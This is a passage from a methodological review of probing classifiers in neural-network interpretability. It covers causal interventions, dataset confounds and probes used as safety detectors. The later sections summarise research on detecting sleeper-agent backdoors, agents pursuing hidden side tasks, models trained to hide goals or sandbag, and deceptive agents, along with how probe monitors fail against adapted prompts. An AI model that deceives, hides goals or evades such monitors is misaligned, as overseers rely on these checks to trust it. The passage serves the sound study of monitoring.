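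Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) asked more directly in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* whether interventions do what researchers intend. *Completeness* measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and the *selectivity of an intervention* measures how little it changes other properties. (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe.) To measure completeness, they train a separate probe on fresh data and compare its predictions after the intervention, P̂, with the intended ones, P*. When the aim is to switch the property to another value,

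C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*),

where δ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and the selectivity of the intervention S, 2CS/(C + S), so an intervention that does nothing scores badly despite leaving other properties alone.

They tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose a verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The target was the grammatical number of "boy", and the property to leave alone was the number of "keys". In the last layer, nullspace projection had a completeness of only 0.33 and a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the representation across their boundaries, for example from singular to plural, instead of projecting it onto them. Its completeness was 1.00 and its reliability 0.83. It was the best method in the last three layers, but nonlinear methods did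 better in the first nine, and no method was reliable in every layer.

Removal may have scored low partly because of how it was measured. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the probes used to evaluate removal were not trained on representations like those it produces. Canby and colleagues recognise this, but blame the idea of erasing a property more than any particular technique. They tested one model and two properties, each with two possible values. Still, when a property has a natural alternative value, switching to that value seems a better test than deleting the property.

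An intervention also doesn't need a probe. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) push the hidden state in the direction that most raises the model's score for one verb form, such as "are", relative to another, such as "is". They report higher reliability than earlier methods on Canby and colleagues' measures, using the language models Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. But the method chooses the direction for its effect on the verb, so a changed verb does not by itself show that the model normally uses the subject's grammatical number.

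### When the output doesn't change

The model may use a property even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. It may use the property elsewhere in the network. Removing phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer made no difference, but when Elazar and colleagues removed them from middle layers, BERT became somewhat worse at filling in hidden words. Linear removal can also leave nonlinear traces. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of the information, losing only 6 to 13 points.

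The researcher may also have removed the wrong direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a study of whether models trained on both images and text use visual representations to solve spatial problems posed in words. They took the difference between a model's average text and image representations and removed that direction. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following written navigation instructions fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose slightly. In the larger Chameleon-30B, removing the direction had no such effect at any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then re-estimated the direction, this time passing real images through the model in the normal way. Removing the new direction lowered navigation accuracy by 33 points more than logic accuracy.

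The same study leaves one case unresolved, in the part of the BAGEL model that handles image understanding. A probe could read one direction there with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing larger sets of directions harmed spatial reasoning, but it harmed the control tasks at least as much. Zhang and colleagues think the spatial information there is entangled with general abilities. If so, this kind of intervention cannot isolate the model's use of it.

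Copying activations from one run of a model into another doesn't require finding a direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. The model represents each patch of an image by its own vector and adds a summary vector. In the final layers, a linear probe could predict the total with over 90% accuracy from the vector of a single patch containing a shape, yet replacing that vector did not change the model's answer. This is expected at the very end of the network, where the model computes its answer only from the summary vector.

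The middle layers showed the reverse. Huang and Chang copied a shape's vector from the model's run on a two-shape image into its run on a one-shape image containing the same shape. The model's answer changed from one to two, although probes could read the total only poorly from such vectors. With three or four shapes, copying often moved the answer in the right direction without reaching the right total, so these vectors probably carry partial information about the count. A researcher who used probe accuracy to decide where to intervene would have chosen the wrong layers. The experiment covers one model and 20 pairs of simple artificial images.

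Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a single probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. The probe detects whether a statement is true from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model that they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

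Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing those that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the whole direction that the probe found changed 18%, so the direction was relevant. But the features with the most weight in a probe aren't necessarily the ones that matter to the model.

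The contrast shrank to 12.2% for the shared features versus 8.5% for the probe-only ones when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", and the answers became slightly less accurate, so the intervention did not make the model honest. The main results come from one model, one layer and one true-or-false task.

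## Choosing data and properties, and wording the conclusion

Probing results from a single dataset may not carry over to others, which is the fourth shortcoming Belinkov lists. Researchers want to know about tasks, such as translation or part-of-speech tagging, but they can only experiment on finite datasets, which represent those tasks imperfectly.

### Datasets and tasks

Differences in the original dataset make it hard to compare architectures. ELMo and BERT have different designs, but their developers also trained them on different texts and with different objectives. If parts of speech are easier to extract from one of them, any of these differences could be the reason. Belinkov notes that some researchers have therefore limited their conclusions to the particular trained models they tested. To draw broader conclusions, they would have to train different architectures on the same data,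 or one architecture on different data. He gives one example of the second approach, a 2021 study in which Yian Zhang and colleagues found that models need less training data to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode commonsense knowledge.

Researchers had paid just as little attention to the size and composition of probing datasets. Common datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked how many examples a researcher needs to tell which of two representations gives a more accurate probe. They repeatedly drew test sets of a given size and counted how often a significance test detected the difference, aiming for at least 80%. When they compared probes that predict tense from BERT and from GloVe, a set of static word embeddings, 1,024 test examples were too few and 4,096 were enough.

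They also offer a formula for estimating the number of training examples N from a small pilot study:

N = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / (R₁ − R₂)².

R₁ and R₂ are the two probes' accuracies in the pilot, |F| is the number of possible probes, and δ is the accepted chance of failure, set at 10⁻⁸. For BERT against GloVe, the formula gave between 158,000 and 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot. The calculation also appears to include a counting error. A linear probe on BERT has 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, which makes (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes, but Zhu and colleagues use 2³² × 769. With the correct count, a gap of 3.4 points would require more than 100 million examples. The repeated sampling doesn't depend on the formula, so it is the better way to choose the number of examples.

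### A probe that learned the format

More data does not help if the labels always go together with something else in the data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes that distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. Test questions usually come from benchmarks with a rigid layout, so such probes could be detecting only the layout. Other researchers had taken the probes' success as evidence that language models recognise when someone is testing them.

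Devbunova trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,076 benchmark questions and an equal number of chat prompts of similar length. Another language model then rewrote chat prompts in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe at layer 24 classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. When the rewriting made the prompts sound academic but kept their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

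Adding rewritten chat prompts and conversational test prompts to the training data reduced the 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova's conclusion that the new probe had learned the underlying concept goes too far. All the user requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chats, and all the test prompts came from other datasets, so the probe may have learned to recognise the source. The conversational test prompts were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, and it isn't obvious why a model would treat them as tests.

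Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, report a larger drop, but it is weaker evidence. Their probe on Qwen3-14B distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy. After they removed linear traces of "format" from the representations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. However, each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, and their format features included which benchmark a question came from, so removing those features in effect removed the label. Accuracy would have collapsed whatever the probe had learned. They acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave for later the more informative test of removing only the number of answer options and the length of the response. They are still right to warn that when every class comes from its own dataset, probe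 accuracy cannot show whether the probe detects the class or the dataset.

### Properties chosen in advance

The last shortcoming is that researchers must decide what to look for before they train a probe. This restricts them to properties that someone has already labelled, often only in English, and to properties they expect to matter for the original task. A probe trained on standard part-of-speech tags will not show that a model groups words differently.

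Julian Michael, Jan Botha and Ian Tenney tried to loosen this restriction in 2020. Their probe learns clusters of representations that help predict a given property. Some clusters matched known categories, such as phrases that refer to people, while others matched categories that datasets do not usually label. Belinkov calls their work an isolated effort, and the method still requires a property to start from.

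Researchers have since turned to dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes the sparse autoencoder. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains that researchers supply the concepts in probing, while dictionary learning extracts them from the representations. The extracted features have no names, so researchers must interpret them afterwards, and their expectations can influence that interpretation too.

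### What a probing result can support

After listing so many limitations, Belinkov asks what probing is good for. His answer depends on the claim. Absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support. Better controls and measures do allow relative claims, for instance that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. To claim that the original model uses a property, researchers need an intervention. His advice comes to roughly this:

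| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable from the representation | Accuracy compared with a baseline and an upper bound, plus a suitable control |
| The property is easier to extract from one representation than from another | A measure that includes the probe's effort, such as description length |
| One type of probe is better than another | Accuracy and complexity across a range of probes |
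| One architecture learns the property better than another | Both architectures trained on the same data |
| The original model uses the property | An intervention on the representation |
| The representation is good | None that probing can supply; make a relative claim instead |

Belinkov doesn't expect every study to run every check. He suggests a control task for properties of words and a control dataset for properties of sentences. But a control task tests the probe, while a control dataset tests the original model, so one can't really replace the other. Someone probing for a sentence's tense may need both.

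He also admits that few probing results had helped anyone build a better model. One exception was evidence that lower layers of language models deal with local patterns and higher layers with global ones. Partly because of this evidence, Qingqing Cao and colleagues redesigned a question-answering model in 2020 so that its lower layers process the question and the passage separately and only the higher layers combine them. In 2019, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues trained the middle layers of a speech recogniser on phonetic labels, partly because Belinkov and James Glass had probed such systems for phonetic information.

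### How later researchers use the survey

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks and what it offers AI safety. It cites Belinkov, along with Hewitt and Liang, for the point that high probe accuracy does not imply causal relevance. Its co-authors include Yanai Elazar and Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the studies of amnesic probing and Pareto probing, respectively, that Belinkov reviewed.

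Three of their six standards for probing studies match Belinkov's advice: reporting a control task, testing causal relevance with an intervention, and distinguishing encoding from use in the conclusion. Two others add to his advice by calling for results from all layers instead of only the best one, and for checks that findings hold across random seeds and data splits. The remaining standard, using the simplest probe unless there is a reason for a more complex one, is firmer than Belinkov's position. The standards do not cover upper bounds or the choice of original dataset.

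Barez and colleagues also list appropriate and inappropriate uses of probes. They approve of comparing layers, checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, generating hypotheses for later interventions, and establishing that information is present. They reject concluding from a probe's low accuracy that information is absent, as several early papers did. Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT's vectors contain all the information in the text, so establishing that some of it is present is less informative than it sounds.

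Other recent papers cite the survey without claiming more than it does. Tiwari and colleagues cite it for the wide use of linear probes and, alongside Hewitt and Liang, for the gap between probe accuracy and causal role. Zhu and colleagues cite the preprint as an overview. Later researchers do cite Hewitt and Liang's paper for more than it shows. Tiwari and colleagues also cite that paper alone for the point that a model may not use decodable information, although its control tasks measure how much the probe memorises.

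Citations are a poor measure of the survey's influence, because the distinction between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is older. Hupkes and colleagues drew it in 2017, and by 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues were testing for such use by intervening on the model. Researchers can also learn the distinction without reading the survey. Sahoo and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for a related warning but do not cite the survey, and Devbunova cites neither.

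### Probes as detectors

Someone who wants to explain a model's behaviour needs to know whether the model uses a property, but detecting a behaviour only requires a decodable signal, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger. MacDiarmid's team gave the model questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no" written in, and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers. Projecting new activations onto that direction identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, though the direction came from examples without the trigger. They thought triggered inputs were so distinct that many directions would have separated them, so this was probably an easy case.

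A detector also has to work on data unlike its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to recognise harmful requests. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets, but only 0% to 43% on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. The probes had largely learned phrasing. When Wang and colleagues made the requests harmless, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes still classified most of them as harmful. Rewording these harmless requests raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. Each probe that failed on unfamiliar requests was trained on only one harmful and one benign dataset, so narrow training data may explain much of the failure. In 2024, Belinkov, Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in language models' answers, which also generalised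 poorly across datasets.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that varied training data helps but is not sufficient. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs such probes in Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One existing design averages scores over the whole prompt, which can dilute a short harmful passage. Their MultiMax probe uses the highest score instead:

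f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the transformed activation for token j, and each vector vₕ learns to look for a different sign of harm. This handled long prompts better, but the probes also needed varied training data to generalise broadly. Sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to a language model gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. None of this did much to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the defences.

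In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model should have known was false. The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had been told to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In two simulated environments, the best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models reading the agents' actions. In the first environment, the probes were still improving with more data when the full training set was used.

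Some of these probes are small neural networks that read many layers and tokens at once. In an explanatory study, researchers would have to consider how much such a probe had learned by itself. This hardly matters for a detector that works on new data, so Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best-performing probe makes more sense for detectors than for comparing representations.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be true from one model and false from another, so the text alone doesn't show whether the model is lying. The probes' AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, but 63% for a model trained to hide its mathematical ability. The probes added little, since their median AUROC across the eight models was 90.8%, compared with 91.3% for a score based only on how likely the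 model was to admit or deny lying.

Real examples of misbehaviour may be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used one to ten positive examples to train probes for spam and dishonest answers. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of an equally small number, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by three percentage points.

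A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates a monitor needs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, a linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts produced by another, Gemini. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in the transcripts, and its success is not evidence about Gemini's representations.
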